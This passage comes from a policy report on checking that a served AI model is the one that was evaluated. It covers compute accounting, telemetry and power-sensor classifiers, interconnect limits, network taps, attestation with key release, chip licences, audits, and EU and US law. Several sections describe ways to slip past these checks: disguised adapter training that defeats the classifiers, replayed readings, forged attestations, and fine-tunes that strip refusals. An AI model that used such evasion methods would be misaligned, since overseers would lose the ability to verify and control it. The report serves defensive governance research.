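None of these proposals includes a measurement of how much computing would remain unexplained in a working data centre. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A three-and-a-half-hour fine-tune on one chip uses about one two-millionth of that, so the unexplained share would have to be smaller still to rule one out. If the accounts left 1% unexplained, a developer could use 72,000 chip-hours without declaring them. That is too little to train GPT-3 but enough for about 20,000 such fine-tunes. Baker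 and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, where an error of 1% matters much less.

The third method depends less on total compute, since a fine-tune might show up as an unexpected pattern on one chip even if it barely changes the total. It works only if a verifier can reliably tell training from inference.

### Telling training from inference

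Training has a physical signature, because it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference and repeatedly updates the weights.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power use, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. These readings reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, the classifier was 98.2% accurate. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the periods without training.

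They then tried 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or slowing the chip down. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. It did worst when an attacker who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked used a single GPU to train a small adapter between inference jobs. It caught less than half of this training if its own training data hadn't included that disguise. Someone might train a small adapter in this way to secretly remove a model's refusals.

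False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. In a data centre with 10,000 chips all running inference, a 3.06% error rate would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any moment. The verifier could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training. The method also needs tamper-proof readings, because an operator who controls the software could replay readings recorded during a legitimate job.

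An external sensor removes the need to trust the operator's readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million measurements a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. It relied heavily on the brief, deep dip in power that occurs when a model updates its weights.

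Adapter training diluted with inference was again the hardest to detect. A classifier trained on other disguises caught 48–88% of it, and adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises tested slowed training by 28–69%. That would be a serious delay for a developer with a large training run, but would add only a few hours to the example fine-tune.

Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule so that it raised no false alarms on their 420 recordings of ordinary inference and other computing. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. Ten thousand chips produce 173 million five-second recordings a day, so even a rate of one in a million would mean 173 false alarms daily. The sensor would also have to record continuously. Every ordinary training recording contained at least one weight update, and the attack that removed many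 of Llama 2's refusals needed only five updates in total, so occasional five-second checks would probably miss it.

Even a perfect classifier would only show that some training took place. A company that offers fine-tuning to customers runs many legitimate jobs, and the verifier would have to match each one to a declared customer, dataset and result. An insider could file a false declaration for a secret job, and the verifier could expose the lie only by checking the job itself.

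### Restricting chips to inference

If chips could only run inference, nobody could fine-tune a model on them, so the verifier wouldn't need to check them for training. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could by default run only workloads that an authority has signed, such as a particular model with particular safeguards. Developers would need a licence to run anything else. Most chips that serve models could then operate without a licence, and the verifier would have far fewer chips to watch.

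If the hardware enforced such a rule, it would block both the fine-tuning and the use of an altered model on those chips. But the authority would have to sign every approved update, and it might sign a model whose dangers become clear only later. Petrie and colleagues also consider letting small, isolated groups of chips run anything, reasoning that bad actors can always find some unmonitored computing power. That exemption makes sense if the goal is to limit the largest models, but it would allow many fine-tunes.

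A simpler restriction limits how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. In a large training run, many copies of a model must constantly share weight updates, whereas copies that answer requests can work separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else.

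Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype with two servers, each containing two A100 GPUs. Training sent 2–3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second and image generation peaked at around 700. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second, and all the inference jobs stayed within it once they had loaded their models. DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections, exceeded the limit. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but still produced bursts of up to 200 megabytes a second.

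Limits on connection speed don't stop someone from fine-tuning a model inside one group of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge this gap and leave open whether the limits would work against adapter training. The small amounts of data involved suggest they wouldn't. At two bytes per token, a dataset of 10 million tokens takes up 20 megabytes and would cross the slow connection in 20 seconds. Sending out a 100-megabyte adapter would take less than two minutes, while a full copy of the altered 70-billion-weight model would take about 39 hours.

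The limit could still help a verifier control which models enter a group of chips. Loading a model takes far more data than the limit allows, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts. That server could check the weights' hash against an approved list. An operator would then have to make any changes to the model inside the group or bring them in as a small adapter. A dishonest operator could falsify the prototype's readings, because its monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines.

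### Checking what leaves the data centre

Network taps examine the content of the traffic as well as its volume. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the verifier needs evidence that identifies each job, because it isn't enough to know how much training a data centre did or how it divided its computing between training and inference.

In this design, the verifier keeps the hashes that the taps produce and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks random samples, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated computing facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) would place the taps where a whole cluster connects to the outside world, which takes far fewer devices than monitoring every chip.

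Taps at the edge of a cluster would not rule out fine-tuning inside it, but they could make the altered model much less useful, because its answers would have to leave through a monitored cable. If the operator declared them as answers from the approved model, rerunning that model on the same inputs would usually reveal the difference. Smuggling out an adapter would also be risky. A 100-megabyte adapter disguised as ordinary 1,000-token replies would fill about 50,000 of them. A verifier that recomputed 1% of replies would check about 500 of these and almost certainly notice, though it would miss a single altered answer 99% of the time.

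A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the operator cheated. Cankaya points out that a software error or a random memory fault could also cause one, and that an operator who expects to get away with blaming a malfunction has less reason to comply. Both sides would therefore need to test the system for typical faults and agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, two organisations have built prototypes using physical taps, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. Neither has shown that the method works against a hidden fine-tune in a full-size data centre. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unsolved engineering problems, including how to split optical signals without weakening them too much and how to make enough taps that can handle the traffic. The note recommends starting with a demonstration on servers that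 only run inference.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what a data centre computes, but could do so after five years of serious effort. To show that no undeclared fine-tuning took place, a verification system would need to cover small jobs as well as large ones, and the operator would have to keep every copy of the weights inside the monitored data centres.

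## What can attestation do once someone else holds the weights?

Attestation helps against a fine-tuned model only if someone checks which weights are running and can act on the result. A person with a private copy of the weights can usually avoid such checks. Developers can prevent this by distributing only encrypted weights, and cloud companies or chips could block unapproved models. These measures can stop an altered model from running, but they also give someone the power to decide who may run a model.

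### The case for attestation

Ansari's September survey makes the strongest case for attestation. It distinguishes monitoring, which records what a model does, enforcement, which restricts what it does, and verification, which provides evidence of which model is running. A fine-tuner can retrain a model so that it no longer sets off safeguards that depend on its behaviour, but can't run the altered model in the same attested environment without changing the evidence. Ansari concludes that verification succeeds against a fine-tuner, while monitoring alone and enforcement alone fail.

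The survey covers 20 mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each one against 12 types of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner. The ratings most relevant to fine-tuning are:

| Mechanism | Weak fine-tuner | Medium fine-tuner | Strong fine-tuner | State-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
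| Enclave attestation | Partial | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Reports of capability tests | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Hardware certificate for each answer | Partial | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Inadequate |
| Filters on answers | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
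| Suspending or shutting down a model | Partial | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |

These ratings support the conclusion only weakly. Of the 60 ratings against fine-tuners, four are "adequate", and three of those are for test reports. Ansari says these three need reconsidering, because a capable adversary could skip the test, substitute another model or publish only the good results. That leaves one "adequate" rating, for enclave attestation. Oddly, attestation is also rated higher against a medium-capability fine-tuner than against a weak one, who should be no harder to catch.

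A second rater repeated the assessment for seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74, but with so few mechanisms, one different rating would have moved it by about 0.13. More importantly, the second rater assessed only how ready the mechanisms are for use, so the ratings against adversaries are Ansari's judgement alone. Those for enclave attestation assume that providers will soon offer it to their customers.

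Zero-knowledge proofs should probably be rated higher than "not applicable", because a server running fine-tuned weights has practically no chance of proving that the original weights produced an answer that the fine-tuning changed.

Enforcement can also do more than the ratings suggest. A fine-tuner can train away a model's refusals, but not a separate filter that the provider runs on its answers, and the provider can still suspend the fine-tuner's account. Ansari acknowledges this and says the ratings deliberately exclude such outside controls. When the fine-tuner is a customer of a fine-tuning service, these controls may matter more than attestation, because the provider already knows that the customer has altered the model.

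The survey rates the mechanisms much lower against a state that runs models itself. It rates 17 of the 20 inadequate and the other three only partial, mainly because the state can use its own servers, where a commercial provider's records and filters don't apply. Enclave attestation gets a partial rating because a state can't easily forge the signature, though it might be able to compromise the chip maker's keys.

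### When nobody asks for an attestation

Ansari's argument works only if someone requires the attested environment. Otherwise the fine-tuner can run the altered model somewhere else, and all that anyone can observe is that an attestation is missing. How suspicious this is depends on how many honest services provide one. Suppose a share $p$ of all services secretly run an altered model, none of these can produce a valid attestation, and a share $a$ of the honest services do. The chance that a service without an attestation is running an altered model is then

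$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

Suppose 1% of services run altered models and can't attest to them. If 5% of the honest services attest, a missing attestation raises the chance that a service's model is altered from 1% to only 1.05%. If 99% of them attest, it raises the chance to about 50%. The largest providers don't currently offer attestations to their customers, so a missing one is almost no evidence of alteration.

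**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download a published model, and fine-tuning it is usually allowed. A customer who wants the original can choose a host that attests to the published hash. But many customers want a fine-tuned version, so a different hash isn't suspicious in itself. Those customers would need a record of who changed the model and how.

Someone who removes the refusals and runs the model at home has no customers to satisfy with an attestation. The police can't infer anything from its absence either, because private computers don't normally produce one. Petrie and colleagues expect that governments will still need ordinary intelligence work to find terrorists who use AI on unmonitored chips. The developer can act only before release, by deciding whether to publish the weights and what knowledge to leave out of them.

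**Stolen weights.** A thief who runs an unaltered stolen model in a genuine enclave can get a valid attestation. The attestation report identifies the weights the server loaded but doesn't show whether its operator has a right to them. If the thief fine-tunes the model first, the report contains an unfamiliar hash, which could belong to any private model.

If the thief sells access to the public, the developer can compare the service's answers with its own model's and, if they match closely, ask the hosting company or a court to shut the service down. If the thief uses the model privately, nobody outside can notice that an attestation is missing.

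Some deployers run a licensed model on their own hardware, as a bank might. The developer, the bank's customers and its regulator could all demand an attestation, and if the contract or the law required one, failing to provide it would be a breach they could act on. A valid attestation would still be weaker evidence than one from a neutral host, because the bank has physical access to the machines.

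A military or intelligence agency may have no outside customers and no regulator that can inspect it. If an agreement required attestation, other states could object when it was missing. Without an agreement, a missing attestation would show only that the agency keeps its work secret, as such agencies normally do.

### Releasing the key only to an attested server

A developer can act as the relying party itself. It gives customers an encrypted copy of the weights and releases the key only to a server that passes an attestation check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for this, and the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from September 2026, uses a similar one. Combining the two, key release works as follows:

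1. The developer encrypts the weights $W$ with a key $k$, then encrypts $k$ with a second key $K$:

$$C = \mathrm{Enc}_k(W), \qquad c = \mathrm{Enc}_K(k).$$

The customer can store $C$ and $c$ on ordinary disks. A key service keeps $K$.

2. The customer's server starts the serving program in a secure enclave. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
3. The enclave sends the key service $c$ and a fresh report signed by the hardware, which contains the hash of the serving program and the temporary public key.
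4. The key service checks the report as in ordinary remote attestation and compares the program's hash with a list of approved programs.
5. If everything matches, the service uses $K$ to recover $k$, encrypts $k$ with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the enclave that produced the report can read it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins answering requests.

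Someone who copies the customer's disks gets only encrypted data, which is useless for fine-tuning. An operator who changes the serving program, for instance to save the decrypted weights or load an unapproved adapter, doesn't receive the decryption key. Unlike a signature that a user might never check, withholding the key blocks the attack before the model can run. But it protects only the encrypted model. The customer can still run a fine-tuned open-weight model on the same machine.

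The Weight Custody Manifest comes from OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes the company's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, as saying that the manifest "protects the model from the customer". The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved serving programs and the hardware evidence they must provide. The developer and the custodian who runs the key service both sign it. The key service must keep its own record of trusted manifests, because otherwise an attacker could write, sign and present a more permissive one.

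Permission also expires, so the server must renew it at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop answering requests and erase the key. With daily renewal, a server could keep running for up to 24 hours after the developer withdrew its approval. This works only if the serving program has a reliable clock and actually erases the key from memory.

Siddique demonstrated the standard in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The key service released a key for an approved program hash and refused one for a changed hash. However, both requests used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, without a model or an enclave. All 91 checks in the public test suite passed, but they cover the protocol's logic and leave out the cryptographic check of the GPU.

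According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration shows that the software applies the rule correctly, but the evidence that it works on real chips comes from the company.

### How the weights can still leak

Key release can't control use of the model once someone has an unencrypted copy. That person can fine-tune it on any suitable computer without a key, and the developer can't stop them by withdrawing permission.

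The easiest copy of the weights to steal may be one the developer forgot about. Training usually leaves unencrypted weights in the developer's storage, and there may also be backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copies after encryption, or training in an enclave so that unencrypted weights never exist outside it.

An intruder can also attack the key service. How hard this is depends on where the service runs:

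| Location of the key service | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the cloud that hosts the model | Already supports enclaves | An intruder with the developer's administrator account can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| On the developer's own machine | An intruder in the cloud account can't change its rules | The developer must check attestations correctly and secure the connection |
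| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

A RAND report on securing model weights in effect requires the enclave option for its two highest security levels, which are meant for models with dangerous capabilities.

The approved program could also leak the weights. If it has a function that exports them, it will still receive the key and can then run that function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code and confirm that the program was built from it.

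A signing key extracted from a chip is more damaging here than in ordinary attestation, because an attacker who forges a single report for the key service gets the model's key and can keep the weights permanently. An operator who forges reports to hide an altered model has to keep forging them for as long as users check, and risks discovery each time. The developer can give attackers fewer opportunities by keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to start. Logging every use of the key may reveal a theft, though only afterwards.

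Key release also doesn't restrain a dishonest developer that has its own unencrypted copy. For very dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider hiding the weights even from the developer, starting when pre-training begins. The developer could then fine-tune the model only through an approved program, which could record every job. This would be one of the few ways to stop the developer from secretly fine-tuning the model, but only if someone else controlled the keys and the list of approved programs.

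### Clouds and chips that refuse unapproved models

If the weights are already public or stolen, the developer has no key to withhold, so only whoever controls the machines, most obviously a cloud company, can refuse to run the model. Ansari's April paper on hardware governance says cloud companies could already refuse to deploy unlicensed models, since they routinely suspend accounts and limit access to chips. They also impose their own conditions on other companies' models. For example, when customers send images to Anthropic's models through Google's cloud, Google scans the images for child sexual abuse material in addition to Anthropic's own filtering.

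The cloud company would need a list of approved models, because anyone could evade a list of banned ones by changing a single weight to produce a new hash. Every legitimate fine-tune would then need its own entry, which would be a lot of work when customers create hundreds of thousands of them.

Checking the list is fairly simple when the cloud company loads the model itself. But a customer who rents a whole machine can load anything, and if the machine runs in protected mode, the cloud company can't read its memory. The company would have to require an attested loading program that reports the hash of every model. Even then, the customer could move to a less strict provider or buy a server, where no cloud company could check the model.

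Chips that run only approved workloads would cover those servers too. They would need a licence that expires, because an owner who controls the chip's connections could block a shutdown signal. The April paper describes a design with 10,000 small circuits spread across a chip, each of which stops working unless someone renews its licence. At about 40,000 transistors each, they would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

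Another proposal would slow a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its normal speed. That would make a large training run impractical, but not necessarily a fine-tune. The three-and-a-half-hour job in the earlier example would take 350 hours, or about two weeks, on one such chip, and the owner could also divide it among several chips. Enforcing a rule against fine-tuning would therefore require stopping the chip completely or checking every job, however small.

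Neither design exists as a working product, and Ansari says both need further research. Even after manufacturers added such controls, people could keep using the chips they already had.

### Central control and its safeguards

Whoever can withhold a key or a licence can misuse that power. A hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers could lose the model at the next renewal over a price dispute. A government that issued the licences could shut down the computers of a political opponent or a rival country. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global scheme would have significant potential for abuse. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement for this reason, even if the technical problems are solved.

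Petrie and colleagues propose several safeguards. Several major states would have to approve every rule, so that none could easily use the scheme for its own political ends. The chips' designs would be public so outsiders could look for hidden functions. A permanent set of basic permissions would keep some kinds of computing available after a licence expired.

Requiring several signatures would help against abuse by one government, but less so if the signing states share an interest in excluding everyone else. Nobody has built a prototype of such joint control, and it isn't clear what should happen if one state stops responding. A mistake in the permanent permissions would also be hard to correct later.

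Petrie and colleagues also suggest using the chips only to verify claims, which would give governments no new power to stop anyone's work. States would probably accept this much more easily, but the chips would no longer block an altered model, and someone who already ignores requests for an attestation could ignore requests to verify claims too.

Their broader reply is that governments will agree to a scheme like this only if they come to think AI is about as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In that case they would probably impose oversight anyway, and the chips could make it less intrusive and put several countries in charge. That is a reasonable argument for developing the technology in advance, but a much weaker one for central control over the models people use now.

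For key release alone, the problem is smaller, and a contract could deal with much of it. The hospital could insist on an independent custodian and a notice period before it loses access. But if the notice period also applied after a security breach, a compromised server could keep running until the period ended.

### The cost to open research

Researchers need usable weights to study a model's internal activity or to test how it responds to fine-tuning. Much of the evidence that fine-tuning easily removes refusals comes from open-weight models such as Llama 2. If models ran only in approved programs, researchers would need permission for experiments that the developer or the authority might not welcome. Small companies would also have to get approval for each new version of a model, which would burden them more than large companies.

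One reply is to use key release only for models whose weights the developer would not publish anyway. This could increase access to those models, because a developer could let a university or a foreign customer run the model on their own machines with less risk of losing control of the weights. An approved research program could also let outsiders examine the model's internal activity without copying the model. But they could do only what the program allowed, so this would be a poor substitute for having the weights.

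Leaving small groups of chips unrestricted, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, would protect much academic work, but an attacker could use the same exemption. An attacker removing a model's refusals may run exactly the same job as a researcher studying how they fail.

### Dependence on a few chip makers

Attestation and chip licences both depend on a small number of companies. According to Ansari, TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the production of advanced chips, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features below 14 nanometres. Rules for chips would be easier to enforce because a regulator would have few factories to watch. However, other countries must trust these companies and the governments that can put pressure on them. A government that forced a chip maker to certify a false key could make an altered model pass any check that relied on that maker.

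A more ordinary risk is that researchers could break the cryptography built into the hardware. Owners might then have to replace their chips instead of updating them.

Public designs for the security processor, such as the existing OpenTitan, would reduce the need for trust. Independent experts could take apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match the design. Cryptographic proofs of inference would remove the need to trust the server's chip, but they can't stop anyone from running a model in private.

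Buying from more manufacturers would make each country less dependent on any one of them, but would make it harder to ensure that every chip follows the same rules. Time to agree on such rules may be limited, because once chips with these controls are in wide use, production may already have spread to manufacturers that leave the controls out.

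## Who vouches for deployed models today, and what does the law require?

Developers mostly vouch for their own models. Outsiders can read a company's safety reports but can't confirm that it serves the model it tested. None of the main AI laws requires the company to prove this. Auditors, cloud companies and regulators could provide more independent evidence, but so far they rarely check which weights are running.

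### What companies publish

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a survey of what they call silent updates, changes to a model's behaviour that a company doesn't disclose. The survey covers nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host other companies' models. They scored the nine developers on 29 questions about version names, change logs, safety reports and similar matters, and asked four more questions about the hosts.

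One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to the services. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't rescore the companies, so a second rater might have judged some borderline cases differently. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers accepted them only after searching specifically for counterexamples.

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
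|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents names that always refer to one exact version | 5 |
| Lists which exact version each general name refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version tested in its safety report | 1 |
| Lets an outsider link an answer to the evaluation of the model that gave it | 0 |

OpenAI had the highest score, 23 out of 37, but its forty-page report on GPT-5 doesn't identify which dated version of the model produced the results. The report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while programmers can request a dated version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07".

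Anthropic is the one company that names the version it tested. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, it says it ran its evaluations on the final released model. However, some of the scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the released model. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that its servers run the version they request.

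Replicate, a commercial service, gives models fixed identities by labelling them with hashes. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator could use the hash to verify that the served model is identical to the tested one, but a remote user still has to trust Replicate that the two match.

When several companies offer the same model, it can also be unclear who is responsible for it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon kept listing it until 10 September. A customer who used the model between those dates was relying on Amazon for a model that its developer had withdrawn.

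### Restrictions on outside tests

Independent testers could partly make up for missing disclosures, but six of the nine developers' terms of service may prevent this. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking, even though it had the highest percentage score in the survey once the researchers excluded questions that didn't apply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI place restrictions on using their services to develop competing products, in language broad enough that it might cover benchmarking.

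In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The two companies compete directly, so the dispute is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. But an auditor who needs to send the same prompts every week can't rely on an account that the company may close at any time.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Testers might have to publish their methods, work non-commercially and notify the company within a fixed period. The notice should come after the test, because a company that knew which account belonged to the tester could send that account's requests to the approved model.

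### Deciding which changes to disclose

Many rules require a company to act after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either term. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three more specific triggers:

- **Capability:** the model's scores on a set of tests change by more than a fixed amount, its refusals change significantly, or it gains a dangerous ability. The company must then evaluate it again in full.
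- **Drift:** the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold. The company must update its documentation.
- **Component:** the company changes the hidden instructions, filters, document search, tools, routing, tokenizer or limits on computation. It must disclose the change within a fixed period.

The triggers would work well for routine updates, but a careful fine-tuning attack could avoid all three. The first two depend on measured behaviour, so they would miss a model that misbehaves only in response to a secret phrase. The third doesn't list the weights. Requiring companies to disclose every change to the hash of the weights would close this gap only for honest companies, because a dishonest one could keep reporting the old hash.

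Companies could also train their models to do well on the fixed tests while the models' behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or keeping some secret, but acknowledge that neither would fully solve the problem. They also leave the exact thresholds open.

### Who could vouch for a model

Any of five institutions could say that a served model is the evaluated one. They differ in how much they can see and what they can do about a mismatch:

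| Institution | What it can see | Whom it has to trust | What it can do about a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own weights, records and servers | Its staff and suppliers | Correct the problem, or hide it |
| Cloud provider | The weights a customer asks it to load | Whoever supplied the expected hash | Refuse to run the model |
| Independent auditor | The reference weights and whatever else the developer shares | The developer, not to hide other systems | Withdraw its approval |
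| Regulator | Company documents and anything the law lets it inspect | Companies, wherever it doesn't inspect | Order changes or impose fines |
| International body | Sites that states declare and open to inspectors | States, to declare every site | Report the breach to other states |

A developer's signature is the easiest of these to introduce. NVIDIA already signs the models in its public catalogue using the OpenSSF format described earlier. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers download models, reports that whoever runs the server still has to check these signatures manually. An altered file can go undetected if nobody checks its signature.

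The cloud provider's check that Chan and colleagues proposed has a more immediate effect, because a mismatch stops the deployment. The data trust that supplies the expected hash would have to be independent. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might lobby it or corrupt its board, and that a government that funded it could put pressure on it. They suggest that the trust disclose its funding, follow strict conflict-of-interest rules and receive a share of the revenue from AI models so that it wouldn't depend entirely on the state.

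If the law doesn't require the checks, the trust could offer a certificate similar to a Fair Trade label. Developers would have a reason to accept the checks if enough customers preferred certified models. Chan and colleagues say they don't know whether customers would care enough to cover the cost.

### How much an audit can establish

An auditor can hold the reference weights for a company that doesn't want to give them to a regulator or a competitor. The strength of the resulting evidence depends on the auditor's access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels, from a short test of one system to continuous verification of a whole company:

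| Level | Typical length | Evidence about the deployed model | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's own statements | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Statistical comparison of the audited and deployed models | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Continuous monitoring, with records of training and computing | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

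They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 is the first level at which auditors check that the deployed model is the one they examined. It should catch careless version changes, but its auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

Level 3 covers more of the company's activities but still wouldn't rule out a small fine-tune. In Brundage and colleagues' example, the auditors conclude that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. A fine-tune that takes a few hours on one chip would be far below any practical size limit.

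Only level 4 is meant to detect small hidden training jobs and model copies that lack safeguards. Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible in January 2026 but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. That timeline looks optimistic, because nobody has yet shown that monitoring can account for every small job in a large data centre.

An auditor also needs to be independent of the company it checks. At every level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and from level 3 up they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. A change in the hash of the weights would be a clear trigger, whereas a company and its auditor could argue for months about whether the model's behaviour had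 changed significantly.

Level 4 might eventually support an agreement between the United States and China. Several proposals would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they depend on unfinished technology. In the April paper, Ansari found that the tools most needed to verify a treaty, such as tamper-resistant counters on chips and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least developed.

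### What EU law requires when a model changes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

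In law, a model is much broader than a file with a particular hash. The European Commission explains how it applies the Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model. A developer could release 100 sets of weights, each with a different hash, and they would legally be one model.

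The developer has to update the documentation and keep assessing systemic risks throughout the model's life. A secret fine-tune would probably breach these duties if it changed the risks or made the documentation inaccurate. But the duties don't require a separate evaluation for every set of weights or give the AI Office an automatic way to notice that the weights have changed.

Different rules apply when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. The Commission treats that person or company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute:

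$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}.$$

For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, the threshold is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The example fine-tune takes $4.2 \times 10^{18}$, so someone would have to repeat it 500,000 times to reach the threshold. At the same chip prices, that would cost about $7 million instead of $14.

A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise. Even the lower threshold is about 8,000 times the compute used in the example fine-tune.

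The European Commission currently expects few modifications to reach the threshold and says it may change its approach as the technology develops. Its underlying test mentions systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle treat someone who removes a dangerous model's refusals as a new provider, however little compute this took. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document is legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

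The one-third figure appears to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's July 2026 summary, mentions no revision. It dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's publication page gives 18 July 2025.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for such models. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's service, it may be unclear which of them made the modification. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, which suggests that a company hosting its customers' fine-tuned models could remain responsible for them.

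The AI Act also lets the Commission itself evaluate a model and request access through the model's interface or to its source code. An inspector could record a hash of the tested weights during such an evaluation, but the Act doesn't require this. In practice, the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

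Companies send their safety reports to the AI Office through a secure platform that confirms who sent them and protects them from alteration in transit. The AI Office has no similar assurance that a company's servers run the model described in its report.

### California, New York and other jurisdictions

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

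SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A company that published reassuring test results while secretly serving a more dangerous version might break this rule. This provides some deterrence, but prosecutors would need evidence of the swap, perhaps from a whistleblower.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on disclosure by the developer.

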